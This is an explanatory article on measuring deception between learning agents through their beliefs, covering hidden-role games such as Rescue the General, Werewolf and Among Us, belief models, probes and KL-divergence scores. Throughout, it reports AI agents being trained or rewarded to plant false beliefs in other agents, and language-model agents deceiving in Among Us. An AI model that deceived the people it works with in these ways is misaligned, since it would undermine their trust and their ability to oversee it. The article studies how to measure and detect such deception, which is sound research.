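# Measuring Deception in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Agents' Beliefs

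## What is deception between learning agents, and why look at beliefs?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When their interests conflict and none of them sees everything, one agent may benefit from another's false belief. Some researchers try to measure this kind of deception by estimating what the misled agent believes before and after the other one acts, and computing how far that belief has moved from the truth. The agent that may mislead is the deceiver, and the agent whose belief they measure is the target. Papers also call them speaker and listener, or signaller and receiver.

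Much of this work uses hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us, in which players do not know who is on which side. These games are useful because the experimenter knows each player's role and can easily check whether a belief about it is correct.

### Learning in a shared environment

At each step, an agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has seen into an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect, usually counting later rewards for a little less. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the general case with many agents a partially observable Markov game. The environment has one true state, and the agents' combined actions determine how likely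 each next state is. Each agent receives only its own observation of that state and has its own reward function, so one agent's gain may be another's loss.

A Go player sees the entire board, but a Texas Hold'em player cannot see the opponents' private cards, which Zhang and colleagues say calls for bluffing, among other things. An agent that cannot see the state must rely on its history, the record of its own past observations and actions. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that policies that react only to the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. An agent's beliefs about another player during a game must draw on that record.

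In self-play, an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. In centralised training for decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use information from every agent during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. Amato, writing about teams with a single shared reward, calls this the most common arrangement and adds that it may also apply in competitive or mixed games. It is convenient for studying deception because, during training, the experimenter can compare what one agent predicts about another's beliefs with what the other agent actually predicts.

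Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained agents in this way on a game they designed, Rescue the General. In its main scenario, four blue soldiers, one green and one red share a map. Blue must drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two soldiers. Red must find the general and shoot him. Green earns a point for each tree it harvests and has no stake in the general. Soldiers cannot talk; they can move one tile or shoot, and each sees only five or six tiles around itself. The red player sees the roles of the soldiers in view, while the others see only an identifying colour, which lets them connect a soldier with what it did earlier.

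### Beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

In this field, a belief is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to the possible states of something it cannot see, such as another player's role. A false belief puts most of the probability on a state that is not the real one. Everyday belief tends to be all or nothing, but this kind comes in degrees, and the experimenter chooses the point at which a belief counts as false.

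A small calculation shows how conduct alone moves such a belief. The numbers are invented, and the game is a cut-down Rescue the General with only two roles for a stranger to have. A blue player assigns probability 0.30 to the stranger's being red and 0.70 to its being green. Blue also knows how the two roles tend to play. Red players chop trees 20% of the time and attack 80% of the time; green players do the reverse. The stranger, who is in fact red, chops a tree. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, weighs each role by how likely it made the action:

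P(red | chops) = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 0.10

After one tree, blue's belief that the stranger is red has fallen from 0.30 to about 0.10, even though the stranger is red. A second tree would lower it to below 0.03, if each choice depends only on the player's role. If the stranger had attacked instead, the same rule would have raised the belief from 0.30 to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63.

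Blue has made no mistake. If the assumed habits are right, about one in ten strangers who chop in this situation is red, and blue happens to have met one of them. How much chopping changes blue's belief also depends on those habits. If red players have learned to chop as often as green ones, and blue knows it, a chopped tree is no evidence either way and the belief stays at 0.30. Red can still hide its role by chopping, but it can no longer make blue surer that it is green. Agents that keep learning may shift from one situation to the other during training.

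To exploit such an update deliberately, the red player needs to estimate what blue will conclude. A belief about another agent's beliefs is called a second-order belief, and the wider ability to model another agent's beliefs, goals and likely actions is called theory of mind. Aitchison and colleagues give the example of a red soldier about to shoot at the general while a blue soldier watches. The shot gives red away if blue knows that red can see the general, but red can perhaps shoot and keep its cover if blue is unaware of the general. Red therefore has to estimate what blue knows to predict what the shot would reveal. The researchers' model stops at second-order beliefs because deeper layers of reasoning brought little further benefit in earlier simulations.

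*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes how one hand-programmed agent, Donald, reasons about deceiving another, Ivan. Donald starts with beliefs about what Ivan believes. It considers a possible answer, works out what Ivan would infer from it, and checks whether that is the conclusion it wants Ivan to reach. It then estimates its chance of success by multiplying two probabilities, one for how far Ivan trusts it and one for how good its model of Ivan is. A "cautious" Donald goes ahead only if the product is at least 0.75, while a "reckless" one needs only 0.25. Learning agents have no such explicit procedure unless someone builds one in. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) builds in something similar, using a learning method that aims to shape the opponent's belief, and it bounds the loss from approximating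 second-order theory of mind.

### The standard definition and its parts

In the traditional philosophical definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This definition combines an effect on the target's belief, a condition on the deceiver's own belief, and an intention.

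A lie deceives only if someone believes it. This is the simplest reason to look at beliefs, because without some evidence about the target, we can't tell whether an attempt to deceive it succeeded.

In two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker causes a false belief, but another part of the definition is missing. In the first, Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, giving him a false belief that she shares. In the second, she tells him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. She does not share this false belief, but she never meant to cause it. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul both times without deceiving him, though some allow for deception by accident or mistake.

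The red player who chopped a tree meets two of the conditions. Blue's belief has moved towards a falsehood, and red does not share it, at least in the sense that red's own role is part of its input. In hidden-role games, the experimenter can meet this second condition with almost no extra work. Intent is harder to establish, because a red player at the very start of training, whose policy is still close to random, will chop trees too, and blue's belief would move just as far towards the falsehood.

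Philosophers have also amended the definition in ways that affect how deception can be measured. Many count it as deception to keep someone in a false belief that they would otherwise have lost. Comparing the target's belief before and after would show no change, so the useful comparison is with what the target would have believed if the deceiver had acted differently. Another amendment requires the false belief to come from evidence that the deceiver brought about. Under this requirement, operating on someone's brain to make them believe in vampires is not deception, and by the same reasoning, neither is an engineer's overwriting of an agent's memory.

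### Why false messages and final scores are poor guides

Agents in Rescue the General don't send messages, so we can't measure deception by checking messages for falsehoods, though that would be simpler than looking at beliefs. Their actions, such as chopping a tree, are neither true nor false. People also mislead through actions. In Kant's example, someone packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

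Even when agents use language, literal truth is an unreliable guide to whether they are deceiving. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. In a short story by Sartre, by contrast, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade is there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving them about where his comrade is.

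A search for falsehoods might miss much of the deception between agents. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us between agents built on the language model Llama 3.2 and sorted the deceptive utterances by type. Equivocation, or vague talk that misleads while staying technically true, made up 91.2% of them, and outright falsification made up 2.2%. I would treat these figures only as a rough indication, because another language model did the sorting and nobody measured what the listeners came to believe.

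Winning is no better as a test of deception. None of the types of deception that Milkowski and Weninger counted predicted who won, but the number of impostors, the players with the hidden hostile role, mattered a great deal. A red soldier can win if it happens to find the general early, or can fool everybody and still lose to four opponents. When Aitchison and colleagues gave red players an extra reward for misleading others, blue players assigned the true roles an average probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 against ordinary red players (the 95% intervals overlap). Red's score rose only from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where a loss is −10 and a win is +10. Scores are even harder to interpret in self-play, where deceiver and target can both improve a lot while the score hardly changes.

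### Hiding the truth and showing something false

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) borrow the military strategists Bell and Whaley's distinction between dissimulation, which hides the truth, and simulation, which shows something false. The paper's example of dissimulation is an escort driver in Paris who has three possible destinations and takes a route that makes some progress towards all of them. One of the paper's two methods hides the agent's goal in this way. From the actions that still lead towards the real goal, it chooses the one that keeps an observer's probabilities over the possible goals as even as possible. In an experiment, 69 people identified this agent's true goal less reliably than an honest agent's, though it became clearer as the agent took more steps.

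An observer who gives each of three destinations a probability of one third does not know where the driver is going, but he has no false belief. If the driver had headed straight for the wrong destination, the observer might have given it a probability of 0.80, which would be a false belief. The chopped tree also creates a false belief, since in a game with two roles a belief in "red" of 0.10 is a belief in "green" of 0.90. It hides the truth as well. *Beyond the Spell* (2024), a logical analysis of misdirection in magic, derives that showing a falsehood also conceals the truth, assuming the audience observes the falsehood and believes it. The reverse does not hold, since the Paris driver conceals the truth without creating a false belief.

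Philosophers disagree about whether hiding information is, by itself, deception. Some speak of "negative deception" when someone loses a true belief or never gets to form it. Others reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that withholding the truth from someone leaves them ignorant rather than mistaken. Anyone who designs a measure of deception has to take a side, knowingly or not, because a score that counts every loss of confidence in the truth will include hiding, while one that requires confidence in a falsehood will exclude it.

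### The dispute over intent

Researchers on artificial agents disagree as much as philosophers do about whether deception requires intent. Sarkadi and colleagues say it does, and they also require the deceiver to have a model of the target's mind. Without one, they argue, a false belief might result from a random action, which would not be deception. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and do not mention intention. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on the study of animal signalling and considers how the system benefits from the false belief. Many papers avoid the question. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of 18 papers in a review of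 deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

These definitions all involve pushing another agent towards a false belief. Measuring beliefs could put a number on that push, whether the deceiver speaks or only moves. Intent remains disputed because a practised strategy and a lucky accident can produce the same number, and researchers don't agree on where to look for a purpose in a trained policy.

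## How can an agent's beliefs be modelled or read?

To measure that push, researchers need to know what the target believed at each point, but most trained agents never state their beliefs. A policy network turns observations into actions through long lists of numbers, and nobody designed any of those numbers to represent another player's role. Researchers therefore use a belief model, which is any procedure that estimates an agent's belief from its history, its internal state or its answers to questions. Some belief models calculate what the agent should believe given what it has seen, while others try to recover what it does believe, which may be quite different.

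### Calculating the belief from known policies

Bayes' rule, as in the tree-chopping example, gives an exact answer if the experimenter knows the starting probabilities and how often each kind of player takes each action. This is often feasible in a simulation, because the experimenter can run every policy and look up how likely it was to produce a given action.

The rule becomes simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. An action shifts the log-odds of red against green by

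ln [ P(action | red) / P(action | green) ]

whatever the belief was beforehand. For a chopped tree the shift is ln(0.20 / 0.80), or about −1.39, and a second tree adds the same again. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, use this as a test for other belief estimates. They correlate the shifts in an estimated belief with the shifts that Bayes' rule requires. They also check the slope, since a belief that always moved half as far as it should would still correlate perfectly.

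The calculation gets harder as games get more complex. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a nine-player Werewolf game with three werewolves, three villagers and three players with unique roles, which allows 10,080 ways to assign the roles. A computer can handle that many, but speech is harder to model because nobody has a table of how likely a werewolf is to make a particular accusation in particular words. The paper's program instead adjusts the role probabilities after each recorded event, according to which way the evidence points, how credible its source is and how much weight that kind of event carries. Anyone can trace why a belief changed, but its accuracy depends on how well the weights were chosen. If players also reason about each other's reasoning, the calculation must include beliefs about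 other players' beliefs, and it grows with every layer.

Even an exact answer from Bayes' rule shows only how far the same evidence would have misled an ideal observer. A trained blue soldier may have been misled more, less or not at all, since it may have lost track of the first tree or never learned that trees are informative.

### Learning to predict another agent

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained an observer network, the ToMnet, to predict what other agents would do. One part of the network summarises an agent's past episodes, and another summarises the current episode so far. A third part uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action and which objects it will pick up. The researchers gave the network no information about how the agents make decisions. For simple agents that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, the exact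 Bayesian prediction is known, and the ToMnet learned to approximate it.

The researchers then adapted the Sally-Anne test from developmental psychology, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away and a child has to say where the owner thinks it is. An agent in a grid maze could see only a 5 × 5 window around itself. It saw its preferred object, then walked away to a subgoal, and when it got there the objects sometimes swapped places. If the agent could see the swap, it became much less likely to turn back. Otherwise it went back as it would have without a swap, acting on a false belief about where the object was. The ToMnet, which was given the entire maze, predicted both patterns, even when its training had never included a swap. It was less accurate about how far the agent could see, and predicted that distant swaps would have some effect.

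To predict agents' beliefs as well as their actions, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the agents an extra output, trained to report where each object was, and taught the ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. They point out that this method needs other agents' beliefs as training labels, and that nobody could supply labels for every fact an agent might have a belief about. An experimenter who controls all the agents can get these labels for a few chosen facts, such as the players' roles. But the ToMnet learns to predict the reports, so if they misrepresent what drives an agent's behaviour, the ToMnet's predictions will too.

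Later systems keep much of this design. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends it to teams. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a similar network to predict a partner's intentions, such as fetching an onion in a cooking game, and this network also learns from labels that the environment supplies. The deception reward in Rescue the General also depends on learned estimates of what other players believe.

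### Building a belief into the policy

A simulator stores the true state, so a researcher can add an output to the policy network and train it to assign that state a high probability. A common loss for this is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true state. If the stranger is red, the loss is 1.20 when the network gives red a probability of 0.30, and 0.51 when it gives 0.60. With enough data and opponents whose policies stay fixed, the output that minimises this loss is the Bayesian belief, and the researcher doesn't have to specify the opponents' policies.

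In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) built a network that computes beliefs from observations and then uses them to choose an action. These beliefs form the concept layer, in which every number stands for something a person can name, such as whether a door is locked.

A few named beliefs seldom contain everything an agent needs, so the network has a second channel, the residual, which passes on a compressed version of the observation. However, the residual might contain its own copy of the information about the door, and the policy might rely on that copy instead of the concept layer. The concept layer would still be readable, but the agent's behaviour would not depend on it.

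To prevent this, the researchers penalise the mutual information between the two channels, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the channels' joint distribution and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. KL divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, here in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For example, if the belief is "locked" half the time and "unlocked" half the time, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when the residual contains an exact copy of the belief, and zero when the two are unrelated.

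Mutual information is difficult to calculate for long lists of numbers, so a helper network learns to predict the residual from the beliefs. The penalty is the extent to which it does better on residuals paired with their own beliefs than on residuals paired with beliefs from other cases. This is meant to be an upper bound on the mutual information, but it is only trustworthy if the helper network is accurate. The full training loss adds up three weighted parts:

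loss = α × (policy loss) + β × (belief error) + γ × (residual penalty)

The concept layer learns only from the true labels, not from the reward. Otherwise, an agent might learn to output wrong beliefs on purpose, because the other agents earn a reward for predicting its beliefs.

The paper also proposes rewarding each agent for predicting the beliefs of every other agent. If a door is locked but agent A believes it is unlocked, agent B's second-order belief should be "unlocked", whatever B knows about the door. An agent's total reward is its task reward minus λ times its average error in these predictions, where λ sets how much they count. Oguntola and colleagues made this a reward, rather than another training target, to draw agents towards situations in which others' beliefs are predictable and will remain so. An agent might learn to watch the others more closely, for example. Predicting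 a true belief earns just as much as predicting a false one, so any incentive to deceive has to come from the task.

The task they chose, physical deception, has such an incentive. Two green agents and a red adversary move around a plane with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Green can work out which it is, because green agents observe a weighted sum of their distances to it. Red has to infer it from how green moves. Green scores by being close to the target while red is far away. Red wants to reach the target quickly, and the episode ends as soon as it touches either landmark, with a bonus for the right one and a penalty for the wrong one. (The printed formula has these two signs reversed, presumably by mistake.) Oguntola and colleagues report these average rewards over five training runs:

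| Beliefs the agents predict | Green's reward | Red's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.889 | −15.32 |
| Their own, on both sides | 2.209 | −15.17 |
| Their own, plus others' for green only | 2.760 | −17.78 |
| Their own, plus others' for red only | 1.636 | −14.01 |

Whichever side predicted the other agents' beliefs did better, and its opponent did worse. With the bonus, green agents sometimes swapped landmarks, and red moved to a landmark more decisively. The researchers call these results preliminary, and all of them come from one small environment. Each variant was reported at the best training settings found for it, and the variants with the bonus had an extra setting, λ, to tune.

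A bigger gap for measuring deception is that Oguntola and colleagues report only rewards, even though red's concept layer contained its belief about the target at every step. Red's reward fell from −15.17 to −17.78, which would fit either red believing the wrong landmark was the target or green merely keeping red unsure.

Other papers use belief outputs mainly to help agents learn. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) trains a "belief decoder" to predict teammates' movements and rewards from an agent's hidden state, which is the network's running summary of the agent's history. The agents don't need the decoder after training, but anyone measuring their beliefs would have to keep it.

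### Belief outputs without labels

*When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) also adds a belief output to a policy network, to decide when agents should exchange messages. A small layer turns each agent's hidden state into eight probabilities that add up to one. An agent communicates with another only if the KL divergence between their probabilities exceeds a threshold. When ten agents searched a 20 × 20 grid for a stationary prey, they succeeded 42% of the time with a threshold of 0.5 nats, compared with 31% for an existing method that learns when to communicate. The existing method did better on a smaller grid.

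Kaman's eight categories have no names, and no training error links them to anything in the world, unlike the numbers in Oguntola and colleagues' concept layer. Suppose one agent gives category 3 a probability of 0.90, another gives category 5 a probability of 0.90, and each spreads the rest evenly over the other seven. The divergence is about 3.67 nats, far above the threshold, but neither agent is wrong, because nothing about the prey could make "category 3" true or false. The divergence can't reveal a false belief, only that the two hidden states differ, perhaps because one agent has found the prey or because the agents are standing in different corners.

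It is also unclear how the categories are learned. According to Kaman, the belief layer learns through the policy's training signal, but the policy reads the hidden state directly, and the communication rule passes no signal back. The paper also claims that all agents communicate at the first step because their beliefs start out uniform, but two uniform beliefs have zero divergence, which can't exceed the threshold. To interpret the categories, a researcher would have to check afterwards which states of the world correspond to each category.

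### Probing a trained agent

A researcher can check the hidden state as a whole in this way with a probe, a small, usually linear model. The researcher fits the probe to recorded hidden states without changing the agent, then tests it on games that weren't used for fitting. This requires access to the agent's internals and a label for each recorded moment.

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) gives a reason to expect linear probes to work. The probability of any future event is its average probability across the possible states, weighted by the belief in each. In the tree-chopping game, if b is the belief that the stranger is red, the probability that the stranger chops next is 0.20b + 0.80(1 − b), or 0.80 − 0.60b. This is linear in b, so if a network keeps its belief in its hidden state and predicts from that belief, a linear probe should be able to find it.

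The same line can be used in reverse to calculate b from how strongly the agent expects another chopped tree. A linear probe therefore cannot tell an agent that represents the stranger's role from one that only predicts what the stranger will do. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) identifies the same problem in one of its test cases, so it compares its probes with controls, including one for the possibility that the model tracks only its next prediction.

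That paper fits its probes to the exact Bayesian belief, whereas many others fit theirs to the true state. I think this matters a lot for deception, because a probe fitted to the true state will use anything in the hidden state that helps it guess correctly. If a red player gives a slight clue to its colour, and the target registers the clue but doesn't act on it, the probe may output "red" while the target still treats the player as green. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge this and define an "internal belief" as the most accurate information that a linear probe can extract. A deception measure built on such probes may miss cases in which the target has the evidence but is fooled anyway.

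There is little evidence from trained game-playing policies. *SkyNet* (2026) fitted linear probes to 44,179 decisions from 150 games with hidden cards. The ordinary agent's internal state held no usable linear trace of those cards. A version trained with additional prediction tasks did better, but its probes explained only about 17% of the variation in the total of the opponents' hidden cards and 8% in the total of the agent's own. These figures are hard to judge without the exact Bayesian belief for comparison, because even a perfect reasoner would know little about the cards if play reveals little about them.

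Probes also become outdated as an agent trains. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which probes an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, collects new data for each stage of training because the probes' targets depend on the agent's current behaviour. In self-play, a probe fitted early in training may therefore give wrong results for the same agent later.

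### Asking a language-model agent

If an agent is built on a language model, the experimenter can show it the game so far and ask how likely each player is to be a werewolf. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models. Researchers have questioned agents this way during games of Among Us.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) makes such answers part of training. At chosen points the model writes down its suspicions and earns a reward based on how well they match the hidden roles. For a list of suspects, the score reflects both how many of the names are right and how many werewolves the list misses. A list records beliefs only coarsely, though. If a player's suspicion of someone falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the list may omit that person both times.

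A model's answers can also differ from what a probe finds. Sobotka and colleagues compared the two in three open language models that played simple matrix games, a form of poker and The Chameleon, a word game with one hidden impostor. The probe was more accurate than the model's answer for four of five hidden quantities. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout. In early rounds, probed beliefs also followed Bayes' rule much better than stated ones. But the correlation between shifts in probed beliefs and the shifts predicted by Bayes' rule had fallen below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games.

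Asking an agent about its beliefs during a game could also change how it plays. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking the questions in separate runs of the model, but the answer then comes from a different computation from the one that chose the action. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it.

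### Calibration

All these methods produce probabilities or can be made to, so it is useful to check whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often things turn out to be true. For example, about 10% of the cases given a probability of 0.10 should be true.

If blue meets 1,000 strangers, 300 red and 700 green, then under the habits assumed earlier, 60 of the red ones and 560 of the green ones chop a tree. Blue gives each of these 620 players a probability of about 0.10 of being red. The actual share is 60 out of 620, or 9.7%, so blue is well calibrated even though it is wrong about the 60 red ones.

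Now suppose that red players learn to chop as often as green ones, but blue's belief output has not adjusted. Of the strangers who chop, 240 are red and 560 are green. Blue still assigns each of them a 0.10 probability of being red, although 30% are. The calibration check detects this mismatch, and the number of red players that blue mistakes for green has risen from 60 to 240.

Good calibration does not rule out deception, and poor calibration may mean that opponents have found a new way to deceive. A calibrated belief can also be uninformative. If blue gave every stranger the base-rate probability of 0.30, it would be perfectly calibrated but would have learned nothing from watching them.

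The check should also suit the estimate's purpose. Poor calibration is a fault if a researcher wants to know what an ideal observer would conclude. But if the aim is to reproduce the beliefs of a particular target that is overconfident, a good estimate will be overconfident too, and a better test is whether it predicts what the target does.

### Readable beliefs and used beliefs

A belief can be easy to read and accurate without affecting what the agent does. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that their agents' belief reports are not "causal" to the policy. The report and the action come from the same hidden state, and deleting the report would not change how the agent acts.

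In Oguntola and colleagues' design, the beliefs feed into the choice of action, but the policy could still learn to ignore them. The mutual-information penalty makes this less likely. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, a study of image and medical classifiers, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) argue that measuring mutual information gives only limited insight, partly because nobody knows how low it has to be. They prefer to intervene on the network, replacing its concepts with the true ones or with those from another randomly chosen case, or replacing the residual instead. If a network depends on its concepts, giving it concepts from another case should ruin its performance, so if performance barely changes, the information must be getting through elsewhere.

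In the physical-deception task, a researcher could pause the game and change red's belief about the target from the left landmark to the right one, leaving the observation and the residual alone. If red uses the belief, it should turn right. A random change of the same size would show whether any disturbance makes red turn right. The researcher should then let the game continue. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a changed action alters the history behind every later decision. Oguntola and colleagues report no such test. If red ignored its concept layer, a false belief there would not show that green had misled it in a way that affected the game.

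Similar tests on language models have had mixed results. Sobotka and colleagues shifted hidden states in the direction their probes had identified. In about 70% of matrix-game trials, against 50% expected by chance, this brought the model's choices closer to those it would make if the new belief were true. For one model playing poker, the result was no better than chance. The models also made poor use of their decoded beliefs. In about 95% of the matrix games, the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play.

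When Okcu and colleagues pushed the hidden state of a single grid-world agent in a direction associated with a particular action, the agent switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random push. Adding a sentence to its written reasoning that endorsed its second choice changed its preferred action in at least 62.5% of cases, even when the agent was nearly certain. The hidden-state edits targeted an action rather than a belief, so they are only indirect evidence about beliefs. The researchers also note that a failed edit does not prove that the agent ignores the information.

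Putting a belief directly into an agent's prompt does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. When Gao and colleagues gave their Werewolf players the role probabilities from their program, the villagers' side won 39% of 200 games, up from 20.5% in matched games without them. But the players' actions matched those the probabilities suggested only about 21% of the time. The villagers' side also gained more when only the werewolves received the probabilities than when only the villagers' side did, and Gao and colleagues do not claim to know why.

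## Which change in belief would signal deception?

Even a researcher who has a reliable estimate of the target's belief at every step, and knows that the target acts on it, must still decide how to measure deception. The measure could be how wrong the target is, how far its belief has just moved, or how much worse informed it is than if the deceiver had done something else. These measures can give conflicting results for the same action, and each gives the wrong answer in some fairly ordinary cases.

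### Two ways to measure distance

Every candidate needs a distance between two sets of probabilities, and researchers often use KL divergence. For probabilities p and q over the same states, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) × ln [ p(s) / q(s) ]

where the sum runs over every state s. The result is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. To find how far a belief is from the truth, we let p be the truth, which gives the actual state a probability of 1. All the other terms disappear, leaving the same cross-entropy that serves as a loss for training belief outputs. When the red stranger chops a tree, blue's distance from the truth rises from 1.20 nats (−ln 0.30) to 2.34 nats (−ln 0.0968).

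KL divergence depends on the order of p and q. It is 0.12 nats from blue's new belief to its old one, but 0.16 nats from the old one to the new one. The order matters much more when one of the two distributions is the truth. If the belief comes first, the divergence is infinite whenever the target gives any probability to a false state, which it nearly always does. If the truth comes first, the divergence is infinite only when the target gives zero probability to the actual state.

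Theorists usually exclude that case by assumption. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021), which models a network where malicious agents push the others towards the wrong state, assumes that the KL divergences it uses are finite and that initial beliefs are positive. Experimenters can't do this, because a language model prompted for a probability may output 0. They can replace the zero with a small number, but the choice of number is arbitrary and changes the distance. Using 0.001 gives 6.9 nats, while 0.000001 gives 13.8. A few such answers can dominate an average.

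Absolute distance, or L1, avoids this. It adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it is symmetric and never exceeds 2. A belief's L1 distance from the truth is twice the probability assigned to false states. For blue, this distance rises from 1.40 to 1.81. L1 and KL also weight errors differently. If the target's belief in the truth falls from 0.50 to 0.40, or from 0.11 to 0.01, the L1 distance grows by 0.20 both times, but the KL distance grows by 0.22 nats in the first case and 2.40 in the second. KL therefore suits a researcher who thinks nearly ruling out the truth is much worse than being unsure of it.

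Papers on deception also apply KL divergence to things other than beliefs. *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (2025) describes work that uses it to compare what an observer would see under an agent's policy with what it would see under a reference policy. A low divergence means the agent is hard to catch, but the comparison doesn't measure what the observer believes.

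### Five candidate scores

Let b be the target's belief before the deceiver acts, b′ its belief afterwards, and t the truth. Let d be the deceiver's belief about the same question, and c the belief the target would have held if the deceiver had acted differently. The table gives five possible scores, in nats, for a stranger who chops a tree.

| Score | Formula | Stranger is red | Stranger is green |
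|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the truth | KL(t ‖ b′) | 2.34 | 0.10 |
| Size of the belief change | KL(b′ ‖ b) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Increase in distance to the truth | KL(t ‖ b′) − KL(t ‖ b) | 1.13 | −0.25 |
| Gap between deceiver and target | KL(d ‖ b′) | 2.34 | 0.10 |
| Gap from the alternative belief | KL(t ‖ b′) − KL(t ‖ c) | 1.88 | 0 |

The size of the change can't signal deception on its own, because it measures influence, which an honest player also has. Blue's belief moves by 0.12 nats whoever the stranger is, but if the stranger is green, that move is towards the truth.

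Distance to the truth is also a poor guide, because it includes error that the red stranger didn't cause. Blue was already 1.20 nats from the truth before the stranger did anything. Subtracting this initial distance from the later distance gives the increase, which is positive when the target moves away from the truth and negative when it moves closer. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses the same idea in belief misalignment, its measure for conversations. The reward that Aitchison and colleagues gave their red players also depends on which way the belief moves.

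The gap between the deceiver's and the target's beliefs equals the target's distance from the truth here only because red knows its own role. The two scores differ if the deceiver is mistaken or unsure. In *Deception in Social Learning*, for instance, even the malicious agents do not know the true state.

For the gap from the alternative belief, the researcher has to choose the alternative. The table uses whichever of the two actions would have left blue best informed, which is an attack if the stranger is red and a chopped tree if it is green. Other choices are just as defensible, and they change red's score a lot:

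- If red had stayed away, blue's belief would have remained at 0.30, and the gap is 1.13 nats.
- If red had played its usual mixture of chopping and attacking, the gap is 1.50 nats on average.
- If red had revealed its role and blue had believed it, the gap is 2.34 nats.

*Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP* (2020) makes this kind of comparison for a robot rover that inspects rocks with an unreliable sensor. An attacker feeds the rover a false reading, and the paper compares the resulting belief with the one a true reading would have produced. If a true reading has probability p and a false one has probability q, the rover's belief in the truth can be up to (p/q)² times as high after the true reading as after the false one. With the probabilities from the tree example, 0.80 and 0.20, the limit is 16. At blue's starting belief, the ratio is 0.63 to 0.097, or about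 6.5, and its logarithm is the 1.88 nats in the table.

### Misleading a target that knows the policy

There is a limit to how much a deceiver can increase the target's distance from the truth, and it follows from Bayes' rule. Let π(a) be the probability that a red player takes action a. Let m(a) be the probability that blue expects a stranger of unknown role to take it, which is 0.30 times red's probability plus 0.70 times green's. That makes m 0.62 for chopping and 0.38 for attacking. Bayes' rule multiplies blue's belief in red by π(a)/m(a), so blue's distance from the truth changes by

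ln [ m(a) / π(a) ]

For a chopped tree this is ln(0.62 / 0.20), or +1.13 nats. For an attack it is ln(0.38 / 0.80), or −0.74. Red players chop 20% of the time and attack 80% of the time, so the average change is 0.2 × 1.13 − 0.8 × 0.74, or about −0.37. In general, the average change when the stranger is red is

Σ π(a) × ln [ m(a) / π(a) ] = −KL(π ‖ m)

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average is never positive. Red's best possible value is zero, which happens when red acts exactly as blue expects an unknown agent to act and blue learns nothing.

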